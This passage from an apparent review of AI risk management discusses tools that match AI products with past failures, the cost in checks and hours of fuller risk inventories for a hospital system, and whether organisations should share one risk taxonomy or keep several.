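*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches descriptions of new AI products with reports of earlier failures. It originally compared the two on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. After 21 people tried it, the researchers added 13 more, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and applicable laws. Most of the additions concern the circumstances of use, which the users noticed and the designers had largely overlooked.

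A language model judged the tool's suggestions better than a simpler system's in 86.2% of comparisons before the change and 91.4% after it. The researchers had also revised the judging criteria in response to the same users, so the rise doesn't prove that the extra features helped.

In *RiskRAG* (2025), 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between AI models, and they explained their choices better after reading the new tool's risk reports than after reading ordinary ones. In *Auspex* (2025), security experts rated threat lists that an AI assistant wrote for their systems, and most agreed that the assistant improved their work. These results are useful, but they don't show that either tool prevented harm.

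### What a fuller inventory costs

The cost that grows fastest is the number of combinations. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied is fairly small, with ten processes, seven data stores and two outside parties, or 19 parts. Suppose an analyst checks each part for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and for each of these considers five kinds of attacker and three kinds of accident:

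19 × 3 × 8 = 456 checks

At ten minutes each, this takes 76 hours. Some of the worst problems arise between two parts, and 19 parts make 171 pairs:

171 × 3 × 8 = 4,104 checks

Checking every pair of parts in the email system would take 684 hours, or about 17 working weeks. If the analyst draws the system's data flows and checks only those 27, the work falls to 648 checks and 108 hours. This method can miss some joint failures, because two parts that exchange no data can still fail together if they depend on the same cloud company. The analyst should therefore also compare the parts' suppliers.

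Keeping the inventory up to date also takes time. Tang and colleagues added 1,688 incidents to their collection for the 20 months to June 2026, or about 84 a month. No hospital could read them all and check its inventory against each one. A hospital could more realistically review its inventory when something changes, such as the model, a supplier or the wards that use the assistant, and also on a fixed date in case nobody notices a change.

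Length can also make an inventory less useful. A doctor with five minutes won't read 400 entries, and may miss the one about unread notes, which doctors most need to see. Linked records help because the hospital can keep the full inventory in one place and give each group its own page.

A long inventory may also create false confidence. Managers who see several hundred entries, each with a named control, could easily conclude that the assistant is safe, even though some of those controls may exist only on paper. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies need procedures to make sure that risk assessments affect decisions. For the hospital, this could mean giving the deputy medical director the power to switch off the booking function and putting the "other" entry on the agenda of every review, even when that entry is empty.

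A small organisation may reasonably skip the full procedure. If the hospital's assistant only drafted notes and had no access to bookings or other patients' records, a short list and a careful doctor might be enough. A fuller inventory is easiest to justify when a system can act without approval or one mistake could affect many people.

### One shared taxonomy or several

If every hospital, supplier and regulator used the same taxonomy, they could add up their incident reports and compare results. Chang and colleagues argue that a common language makes it easier to share information about attacks within and between organisations. Staff who change jobs wouldn't have to learn new terms, and a supplier could answer one set of questions for all its customers.

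But organizations that rely on a shared taxonomy also inherit its gaps. If it had no entry for unread notes, every hospital that relied on it could miss the same problem. For that reason, Koessler and Schuett advise keeping more than one scheme, even for each individual source of risk. Piorkowski and colleagues see no obvious way to single out one existing taxonomy as universally correct or useful.

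Several taxonomies take more work to build and maintain than one. Koessler and Schuett point out that Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models had 23 authors. Few hospitals could spare even one person for this work, but they can use existing lists. A hospital would learn more from two lists that divide the subject differently, such as a list of attacks and a list of harms, than from two lists of attacks that draw on the same research.

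The two positions conflict less if the hospital separates looking for risks from recording them. Staff can use several lists as prompts when they search, then record what they find in one shared vocabulary. The shared vocabulary also reduces the work of translating between taxonomies, because matching ten taxonomies to it takes ten comparisons instead of the 45 needed to match them all with one another.

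Matching terms still requires care, because AIRO and ETSI's ontology define "threat" differently. Treating the two as synonyms would lose the asset and the action that ETSI's definition includes. Regulators could reasonably require one vocabulary for incident reports, where comparison matters most, and let organisations choose the lists they search with.
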